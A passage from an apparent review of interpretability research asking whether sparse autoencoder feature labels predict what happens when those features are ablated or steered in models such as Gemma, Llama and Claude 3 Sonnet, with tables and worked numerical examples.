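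| Arad and colleagues | An SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B or 9B | Probability of projected tokens with and without strong steering | About 60% score below 0.01 | Uses no written labels; depends on the layers sampled |
| Wang and colleagues | A whole SAE | Average label score and average steering score | τ = 0.30, or 0.08 after selecting features | Ranks SAEs and doesn't count individual labels |
| Heap and colleagues | An SAE trained on a trained or random model | Label scores in the two kinds of model | Similar in the largest model tested | Doesn't measure effects |

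## What happens when a labelled feature is removed

Removing a feature, unlike raising it, tests whether the model was relying on it. If a feature labelled "France" contributes what its label suggests, setting it to zero should make "France" less likely wherever the feature was active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE features in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

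### One feature, many contexts

For feature j in context c, the effect of removal is

Δⱼ(c) = φ_c(D(z − zⱼeⱼ)) − φ_c(D(z))

Here z is the list of feature activations at the token under study, and zⱼeⱼ is the same list with every entry except feature j's set to zero. D turns a list of activations back into an internal vector, and φ_c runs the rest of the model in context c and returns the logits. If removing the feature lowers a token's logit, the feature had been supporting that token.

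Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the true internal vector, so they differ only in feature j. In the invented example, removing feature 1 changes the reconstruction from (1.6, 1.2) to (0, 0). Comparing (0, 0) with the true vector, (2, 1), would also measure the reconstruction error. However, using the reconstruction slightly degrades the model in both runs. Adding the reconstruction error back in both runs would avoid this and isolate the feature equally well.

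Removing a feature always pushes the internal vector opposite to the feature's decoder direction. The logit changes can still differ between contexts, because the later layers also respond to the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues measure how well the changes agree by averaging the cosine similarity between them over all pairs of contexts. They count an average of at least 0.8 as one consistent direction. If the average is lower, they check whether the changes point in opposite directions along a single line, fall into a few clusters or stay within a small number of dimensions.

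The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of 65,536 features at layer 12, and five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and give the word that came next | "enlarged", after a repeated run of five words |
| Word Content | Find trigger words among distractors and give the answer the prompt assigns to them | "produce" and "smell" give "find" |
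| PrOntoQA | Apply an invented rule from the prompt | Every storpist is a "stopin" |
| Token Translation | Follow the prompt's format and translate a new word | "apple" gives "Apfel" |
| RAVEL | Recall the country a city is in | Paris gives "France" |

The SAEs were of three types: standard ReLU; TopK, which keeps only the largest activations; and Matryoshka Batch TopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

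### Value-like and pointer-like features

In programming, a variable can hold a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. Hoang and colleagues use these terms for two roles a feature can have. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris may matter whether the prompt is about the capital of France, European cities or tourism, and one might expect removing it to have similar effects in all three cases. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt contains.

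A copying feature can have a clear label and still affect different tokens in different prompts. Suppose a feature activates whenever a sequence begins to repeat, so that the label "repeated sequence" is accurate. Removing it should lower the logit of whichever word came next the first time, which might be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No list of promoted tokens could describe this effect, but the description "promotes the word that came next last time" would predict it in every prompt.

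To find pointer-like features, the researchers took the four tasks other than RAVEL and kept the features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples. They consider translation a mixed case because it also draws on vocabulary the model has already learned. To find value-like features, they trained a mask on RAVEL to select the features needed to change which country the model gives for a city.

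Removing the pointer-like features as a group lowered accuracy more than removing matched random groups did, for every task and SAE type. On Word Content prompts the model had answered correctly, removing nine pointer-like TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The gap was much smaller for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the pointer-like group and 98.3% after removing random groups.

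The effects of removing individual features were much less consistent:

| Logit changes across contexts | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| One line with both signs, or clusters | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Spread over many dimensions | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
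| No class fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Number of features | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The value-like percentages leave out features with fewer than eight measurable effects, and the pointer-like column counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

Value-like features were much more likely than pointer-like features to have effects confined to a few dimensions. They were no more likely to have one consistent direction, which someone steering with a single vector would want, but only three pointer-like features had such a direction, too few to tell whether the two kinds differ.

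The selection rules may explain some of this. A feature that is active in 90% of prompts with different answers would hardly help the model if it always promoted the same answer, so features selected as pointer-like are almost certain to have varied effects. The value-like group is also very broad. For the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries.

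The analysis also doesn't use labels, and a feature can fail the consistency test even when its label predicts the effect correctly. Suppose removing a "France" feature lowers the logit of "France" by 1 in every context and also causes other changes, with a combined size of 1.5, whose directions are unrelated across contexts. The average cosine would be 1/(1 + 1.5²), or about 0.31, far below the 0.8 needed. The low share of consistent directions is therefore good evidence that removing a feature has side effects that depend on context, but weaker evidence that labels are wrong about the main effect.

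### Features that predict a behaviour

A feature can be active alongside a behaviour yet have little effect on it when removed, so the activations people often use to choose which feature to remove can mislead them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

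Their broader comparison covers four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a single feature had an effect, a linear regression of the output on the activations predicted its direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, were right in 91–97%.

The regression's score is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The regression used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and such a prediction can never match a real increase or decrease. The low score therefore doesn't mean that activations predict the wrong direction. A written label might do better, since it can reflect what a person knows about the topic as well as the correlation.

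*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) audited features that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, using eight datasets. Together, SAE activations at the last prompt token predicted errors moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers filtered out features that seemed to track the prompt's format, the answer letters, the order of the options or the topic, and selected 55 of the remaining features for intervention.

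The researchers took up to ten test prompts on which each feature was especially active, and set the feature's activation to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen active features.

Changing the selected features on the text of the question or the options moved the margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, compared with 0.146 for random features. It also corrected more of the wrong answers (0.189% vs. 0.058%), but the same interventions corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. At the last token of the prompt, changing random features moved the margin more than changing the selected ones (0.237 vs. 0.154).

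Even the small advantage on questions and options may have little to do with predicting errors. The researchers had also favoured features whose decoder directions pushed directly towards or away from the correct answer, but they did not apply this criterion to the random features. After an adjustment for the size of the intervention, the advantage remained clear only on the text of the options.

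Stronger steering had a larger effect on average, with the mean change in the margin rising from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four. But the effect grew at both steps, from one to two and from two to four, in only 51.8% of the pairs of features and prompts. This is more than the roughly one in six expected if strength made no difference, so the tendency is real, but it was almost as common for random features, at 46.6%. The direction of the effect also changed with the prompt template and the order of the answers, so a label like "the model is about to be wrong" would be little help in deciding whether to turn a feature up or down.

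Choosing features with larger effects doesn't solve this problem. The researchers also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. At the last token, these features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, 11 times as much as the selected features, but didn't correct a detectably larger share of errors. The HalluSAE features were also active far more often, and 95.5% of them failed the filter for format and topic.

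### Whether the model relies on the feature

A feature can be very effective for steering even if the model barely relies on it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that earlier researchers had found by comparing activations on the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players. One is more active on entities the model can recall facts about, and the other on entities it can't. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature makes the model decline to answer.

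Che and Li first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the share the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. On 400 new questions, they then changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. When they set it near the top of its normal range, the share rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could be noise. The share rose to 49% when they set the feature to the value the published steering reaches, which is nearly four times the highest value they saw on unedited prompts.

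The fair comparison is between increases of 12 points and 1.5 points. The 46-point increase from the published steering method is larger partly because it also changed the tokens after the name.

To test whether the model relies on a feature, the researchers paired each question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity. They then made three kinds of change:

- **Installation** gives the feature its "unknown" value on the question about the known entity. If the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, the model should now decline more often.
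- **Removal** gives the feature its "known" value on the question about the unknown entity. If the model depends on the feature, it should now decline less often.
- **Rescue** starts with a change to an earlier layer that makes the model decline less often. The researchers then restore the feature's original value in a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

Installation and removal are interchange interventions like those Huang and colleagues used on neurons, so removal here doesn't set the feature to zero.

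The removal and installation scores are fractions of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. For example, Gemma declined 86 of 148 questions about unknown entities and 45 of those about known ones, a difference of 41. The tested direction was the difference between the model's average internal vectors for unknown and known entities. Removing it reduced the 86 to 61, for a score of 25/41, or 0.61. Installing it raised the 45 to 56, for a score of 11/41, or 0.27. In the rescue test, the change to the earlier layer reduced the 86 to 64, and restoring the direction raised it to only 66, for a score of 2/22, or 0.09.

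| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 SAE features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown entity" SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known entity" SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

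The two SAE features for entities had only small effects, and all four of their intervals include zero. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from 148 pairs. The interval for removing the "unknown entity" feature runs from −0.12 to 0.29, so the model could still depend on it modestly.

SAE features can pass all three tests, as the agreement features did for the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". But this result comes from changing 147 features across six layers together, so it doesn't show that a single feature with a good label would usually pass.

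Another experiment gives stronger evidence about the "known entity" feature. Across 500 pairs of prompts, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used an entity's common name instead of a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the whole internal vector at one layer and token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that improved accuracy was therefore present at that layer and token, but this feature alone carried almost none of it.

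### The redundancy objection

The effect of removing one feature understates its role if other features carry the same information. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give this as their reason for steering features instead of ablating them. Their study examines how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant, role-play personas and story characters.

The researchers describe two ways that ablation can miss a feature's role. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so it can recompute at one position what the researchers removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was linked to. They give no figures for this check, and if they knew of the link from steering, the check shows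 only that ablation and steering gave different results.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single unit that separates function words from content words changed the network's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper explains that training spreads the distinction over many units, and it recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once.

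How much redundancy hides depends on how later layers combine the information. Suppose features a and b are both 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the behaviour has strength 1 when both are active:

| How later layers combine a and b | Share lost by removing one | Share gained by installing one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(a + b, 1) | 0% | 100% |
| They add up: (a + b)/2 | 50% | 50% |
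| Both are needed: max(a + b − 1, 0) | 100% | 0% |

Ablating one of two features has no effect only if either feature alone is enough to produce the behaviour. If their contributions add up, removing one changes the behaviour by that feature's share, which may be too small to detect when many features are involved. With eight equal features, removing or installing one would change the behaviour by 12.5%. The results for the "unknown entity" feature are consistent with additive contributions, so its label may correctly describe one small part of what makes the model decline.

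The Llama direction looks more like the case where either is enough, since installing it worked well and removing it did almost nothing. But then restoring the direction should also have rescued most of the behaviour, and it recovered only 26%, so redundancy is probably not the full explanation. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for edits, which could weaken both the removal and the rescue results.

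The best way to test the objection is to remove the suspected copies together. Che and Li ran a similar test on a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token reduced refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. The direction would have seemed unimportant from the first test alone. But removing more of the model's state can do more general damage, so such tests need controls like the matched random groups that Hoang and colleagues used.

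Unless researchers remove possibly redundant features together, they could use redundancy to explain any ablation that has no effect, even when the feature does nothing. Redundancy also can't explain why removing a feature would increase the behaviour it was supposed to support.

Steering avoids the problem of redundant copies, but random directions can also produce effects. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths typical of real features. The share that passed their test for a consistent effect on the text was 72% at the earliest layer, 60% at the middle layer and 40% at the latest. Some real features brought out the model's assistant identity or habits, but none of these random directions did. A specific effect that matches a feature's label is therefore much better evidence for the label than a change in the text alone.

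### When ablation and steering disagree

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the texts tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. A label can be right about whether a feature is necessary but wrong about whether it is sufficient, or the reverse.

Strong steering of the "unknown entity" feature supports the claim that pushing the feature far enough makes the model decline to answer, but not the claim that the model normally declines because the feature is active. The first claim may be enough for someone who wants the model to decline more often. Someone who switched the feature off to make the model decline less often would probably see little change.

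The group ablation supports the claim that the model needs the copying features for the task. Their effects on the logits are scattered, so they give no reason to think that adding one fixed vector would make the model copy a chosen word. Controlling the output would require changing the prompt or adapting the intervention to it.

Ablating a feature by setting it to zero can also push it outside its normal range. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature that is usually inactive, but not for one active in 90% of a task's prompts. Removing such a feature may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with its label. Replacing its value with one from a matched prompt, as Che and Li did, gives better evidence about what the model relies on.

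Neither kind of intervention matters much if the feature is only used as a detector. On 800 held-out entities, the "known entity" and "unknown entity" features separated known from unknown entities with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, respectively. Those labels can therefore help flag names the model may not know, even if changing the features does little to its answers.

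## Steering features chosen by their labels

The best-known success in steering a feature chosen by its label involved the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic researchers amplified the feature in 2024, the model talked about the bridge. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a follow-up study of 29 features in the same model, most with labels about social bias, politics or neutrality.

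### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers added a constant in the direction of one feature at a time, with steering factors from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with the question sets MMLU and PubMedQA. They measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model completes a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered both "he" and "she" versions. With the feature "gender bias awareness" at 5, it chose "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead and began to make grammatical errors.

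Stable accuracy doesn't show that a feature does what its label suggests. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that a feature could pass this test by doing very little. Some of Anthropic's features did have large effects within the usable range, and several of those effects matched the labels. Moving the feature "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points.

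Other effects were harder to predict. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature, which someone might do to make the model less biased, increased its gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature labelled as about immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, while the pro-life feature raised them by 21.6. Anthropic concluded that there is "no inherent reason" for a feature's effects to match the contexts that activate it.

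The immigration result is weaker evidence against labels than the gender result, because prompts about abortion also changed the model's answers about immigration. When Durmus and colleagues told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time. When they told it that it generally opposed abortion, it chose them 51% of the time. The model seems to associate opposing abortion with opposing immigration, so even a perfectly labelled pro-life feature could affect answers about immigration. The pattern was not entirely regular, since a prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights gave 41%.

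Anthropic also ran every test on all 29 features and highlighted striking results, without reporting the same tests for random directions. Any search of this size would probably find some large side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects (2026)* describes steering as "rarely clean" and tests whether measurements that take little compute can predict a feature's side effects. Using these measurements to select features made steering cleaner on new text, but which kind of side effect decreased depended on the model.

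### A coffee feature that activates on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering demonstrations on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope SAEs. They added a feature's vector, multiplied by a chosen coefficient, to the model's activations and published one continuation of up to 70 tokens for each setting.

Some labels predicted the effect of steering well. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Raising a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" to a coefficient of 2 changed the drink to coffee.

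The feature in the paper's title is in layer 29 and is labeled "references to coffee". It activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". It did not activate on the coffee terms in a passage about a barista, because the model has a separate token for "coffee". When the researchers lowered the feature to −20 and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Someone who chose this feature by its label to suppress talk of coffee would also have suppressed an unrelated word.

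This label was wrong about the feature's inputs as well as its effects, so better activating examples might have fixed it. Yet it correctly predicted the result of one test, where raising the feature to 10 changed the favourite drink to coffee. Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to words containing "mor", and raising it made the model name Morocco in one prompt and repeat "morning" in another.

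The published outputs include a clearer mismatch between label and effect, in which a layer 18 feature labelled "references to coffee and its cultural significance" promoted tea. At a coefficient of 5, the model named coffee as its favourite drink but went on to praise green, white and rooibos tea. At 10 it described tea leaves, and at 20 and 30 it produced increasingly broken text about tea grades and estates.

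### Wrong label or wrong strength

The label "mentions of tennis and related terms" may be right for a layer 16 feature, even though steering with that feature did not always make the model mention tennis. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", the model chose baseball without steering. At a steering coefficient of 1, it chose soccer and never mentioned tennis. At 2, it chose tennis and named Serena Williams and Roger Federer before moving on to other sports.

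A feature that mainly promotes tennis can produce this sequence if it also promotes other sports a little. Suppose each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the logit of "tennis" and 0.5 to that of "soccer":

| Coefficient | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | Baseball |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Soccer |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Tennis |

Soccer leads at first because it started close behind baseball. The numbers are invented, but they show why the first visible change is a poor test of a label. Chance may also have contributed. The paper includes two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", so some of the text varied even without steering.

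Too much steering can also make an accurate label look wrong. When steered with a feature labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health", the model chose coffee at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6. At 8 its sentences became incoherent, so Ronge and colleagues suggest that the switch to tea was an early sign of that incoherence. The label was still too specific, since the text at 5 praised coffee's flavour and aroma without mentioning health.

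Three features in different layers have exactly the same label, "references to coffee". They needed very different strengths to affect the favourite drink:

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee drinks | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita |
| 10 | Broken text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
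| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee |

All three features made the model mention coffee at some strength in the range tested, but testing only at strength 5 would have suggested three different effects. This may be partly because a model's internal vectors get longer in later layers, so the same addition disturbs them less. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) found this pattern in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

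The right strength also varies between prompts. Louapre steered with a feature that clearly activated on the Eiffel Tower. When asked who it was, the model at a coefficient of 8 claimed to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. A wrong label doesn't explain either the gibberish at 11 or the lack of effect at 8.

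Weak steering is a less convincing explanation for why a layer 18 feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" did not make the model name a pigeon. Asked for an example of a bird, the model named a hummingbird without steering and an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. Ronge and colleagues call the accompanying descriptions correct, but at a coefficient of 10 the model gave the robin's weight as 465 grams, about six times the true figure. The text was already becoming unreliable, so stronger steering might not have helped. This is probably a label failure, although the evidence comes from a single prompt.

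A more systematic approach is to test many steering strengths and check whether the text is still coherent at each one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* does this for a Qwen3 1.7B feature that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it activates where the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature by 1,000 units removed all the disclaimers. At 500 units, the model sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, but only a minority of these replies were fully coherent.

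The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where lowering a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and left the text coherent. An apparent switch of the same kind from another Qwen feature was due to the text breaking down. The usual checks for loops and unusual length can miss such breakdowns, and they found none in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switch, but such switches may not be rare, because the text had already degraded at the steering strengths that changed the model's style.

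### How researchers chose the cases

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a label can mislead, and comparing several cases can reveal different kinds of failure. The "coffin" feature tracks letters, although its label describes a meaning. The "gender bias awareness" label identifies a topic but not the direction of the feature's effect. We can't estimate how common these failures are without knowing how many features the researchers looked at and why they reported these.

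Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative, but argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use steering for safety. That is reasonable for someone who needs a guarantee, but a few failures don't show how reliable the typical label is. Llama Scope's 32 SAEs contain about a million features, so even if only one label in a thousand were misleading, there would be about a thousand misleading labels to find. Demonstrations of success, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, don't show how reliable the typical label is either.

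Most of the coffee labels were some help in predicting the effects of steering. The paper gives steered continuations of "My favorite drink is" for nine features with "coffee" in their labels, and eight of them made the model mention coffee at one or more steering strengths. The ninth, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", produced water and then wine. That feature activates after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Eight out of nine is not a reliable success rate, because coffee is a natural answer to this prompt and the researchers tried many strengths.

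### AI agents that search for features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on a fixed set of 20 tasks, which reduces the problem of hand-picked cases. Each task was to find the best feature for a concept, such as "Portuguese" or "real estate listings", among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write test texts and see which features activated, but they couldn't steer the model, so they chose features from activations alone, much as someone relying on an activation-based label does.

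The activation score measures how well a feature separates eight texts that express the concept from twelve that don't, some of them deliberately confusing, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. A text's activation is the average of its three highest token activations. The AUROC is then the share of the 96 possible pairs in which the matching text has the higher activation, with ties counting half, and

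activation score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

A feature that orders 90 of the 96 pairs correctly scores 87.5, and guessing scores about zero.

For the steering score, the model answers 20 instructions normally, with the feature raised, and with a random direction of the same length added. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. If T is the average rating,

steering score = 100 × max(0, T(feature) − max(T(normal), T(random))) / 4

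The agent Kimi K3 had the best average activation score, 92.9, and a steering score of 30.3. Grok 4.6 had the best steering score, 31.5. Reference features chosen by experts scored 98.9 for activation and 57.8 for steering. Their activation score is high partly because the experts used the evaluation texts to check their choices. These features separated the texts almost perfectly but achieved little more than half of the possible steering effect.

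The two scores use different scales, so the gap between 92.9 and 30.3 isn't a failure rate. A steering score of 30 could mean that every feature raised the rating by 1.2 points, or that 30% of the features worked perfectly and the rest did nothing. Tan and colleagues write that "very few" of the near-perfect separators steered reliably, but they don't give a number.

Their main example, Portuguese, doesn't support this claim:

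| Agents that chose the feature | Activation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 (same feature as the experts) | 100 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40 | 0 |

The scores of 46 and 40 are calculated from the activations the paper lists for each text. In this task, activations predicted the effects of steering well. All three features that separated the texts well also made the model write Portuguese, and the three that failed to steer the model had separated the texts poorly.

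The zeros may also depend on steering strength. The researchers set the strength for the agents' features using five practice prompts, and chose the weakest setting when several did equally well. A feature that had no effect on those prompts could therefore get the weakest setting. The researchers steered the feature chosen by Sonnet, Grok and Luna at half the strength they used for the three successful features. But its outputs already contained errors such as "I' am", so stronger steering might have damaged the text without producing any Portuguese.

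The real estate task is better evidence of a mismatch. Two features separated the texts perfectly, but one had a steering score of 39 and the other 94. A third, with an activation score of 83, separated them less well but still scored 90 for steering. The steering score also doesn't penalise broken text. The judge marked 52.5% of outputs as degenerate for the feature that scored 94, and 32.5% for the one that scored 90, so neither gave reliable control.

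## Cases where activation-based labels do predict effects

The best evidence that activations can predict effects comes from a dispute over AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a language model towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features chosen by their existing labels steered much worse than a simple prompt. Later studies got far better results from SAE features, and one still got good results with features chosen from activations alone.

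### The AxBench result

Wu and colleagues took 500 labels from Neuronpedia for each layer they tested and treated each label as a concept. They raised the labelled feature at 14 strengths while an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model answered ten ordinary instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Wang and colleagues later used the same measure to compare SAEs.

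The benchmark also tests how well each method detects the concept in written text, measured by AUROC. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Detection, layer 20 | Detection, layer 31 | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 0.943 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
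| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights on texts that express the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single steering direction from labelled texts. Difference in means takes the model's average vector on texts about the concept and subtracts its average on other texts.

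The lowest score above zero is 1, so at most 19% of the SAE-steered texts at layer 20 and 14% at layer 31 scored above zero. But a zero doesn't always mean the label was wrong. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "China" and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction, so the total was zero even though the label had predicted the effect.

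Many of the labels also described inputs poorly. Features with the matching label detected their concepts with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.66, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which they say often describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

The last row of the table suggests that better labels would not have improved steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature whose peak activation best separated texts about the concept from other texts. Detection scores rose above 0.9, but steering did not improve. This is the strongest result against the idea that better use of activation data would make it predict effects.

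### Dropping features with weak effects

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. They reran the benchmark on the same two layers and dropped features with low output scores. A feature has a low output score if steering strongly with it doesn't make any of its projected tokens likely.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
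| All, in the rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported gain of about threefold compares the last row with AxBench's published scores. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31, relative to the paper's own unfiltered run. About three quarters of the layer 31 improvement over AxBench's scores therefore did not come from selecting features.

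Several differences could explain why the unfiltered rerun scored higher than AxBench. Arad and colleagues used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew different instructions, such as maths problems for mathematical concepts. They also averaged each of the three ratings over all texts before taking the harmonic mean of the averages, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages over texts. If five answers all score 2 for fluency and 2 for following the instruction, but only one expresses the concept, scoring 2 while the others score 0, AxBench's method gives (2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4. Averaging first gives 3/(1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2), or about 0.86. Averaging first never produces a lower score than AxBench's method, and it raises the score most when a feature works only some of the time.

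Arad and colleagues took the other methods' scores from AxBench, so the comparison with those methods is unreliable. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1 (0.470 vs. 0.401), but even the unfiltered features nearly matched ReFT-r1 in the rerun.

The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average. Arad and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 concepts per layer remained. But no concept can score below zero, so if a share k of the concepts remained at layer 20, then 0.546 × k can't exceed the unfiltered average of 0.293. The strictest filter therefore removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20, and at least 18% at layer 31, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards one of those concepts.

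The removed concepts are those whose features have little direct effect on the tokens they most resemble. Arad and colleagues give examples from other layers, such as one feature whose projected tokens are forms of "engineer" and another whose tokens are forms of "machine". Both had output scores of zero, and steering with them at the chosen strength produced ordinary sentences about buying shoes and wanting to be an architect.

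The result still counts in favour of activation-based labels. The filter doesn't use a feature's label, but the judge checked the steered text against that label. If the labels of features with strong effects had usually been wrong, dropping the weak features would not have helped much. But computing an output score requires steering the feature, so the filter doesn't show that activations alone can identify good features. Arad and colleagues concluded that activations are of little use for this.

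### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported evidence against that conclusion. They took labels from the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rather than from a language model. They collected posts and comments from 11 of its forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a particular tag.

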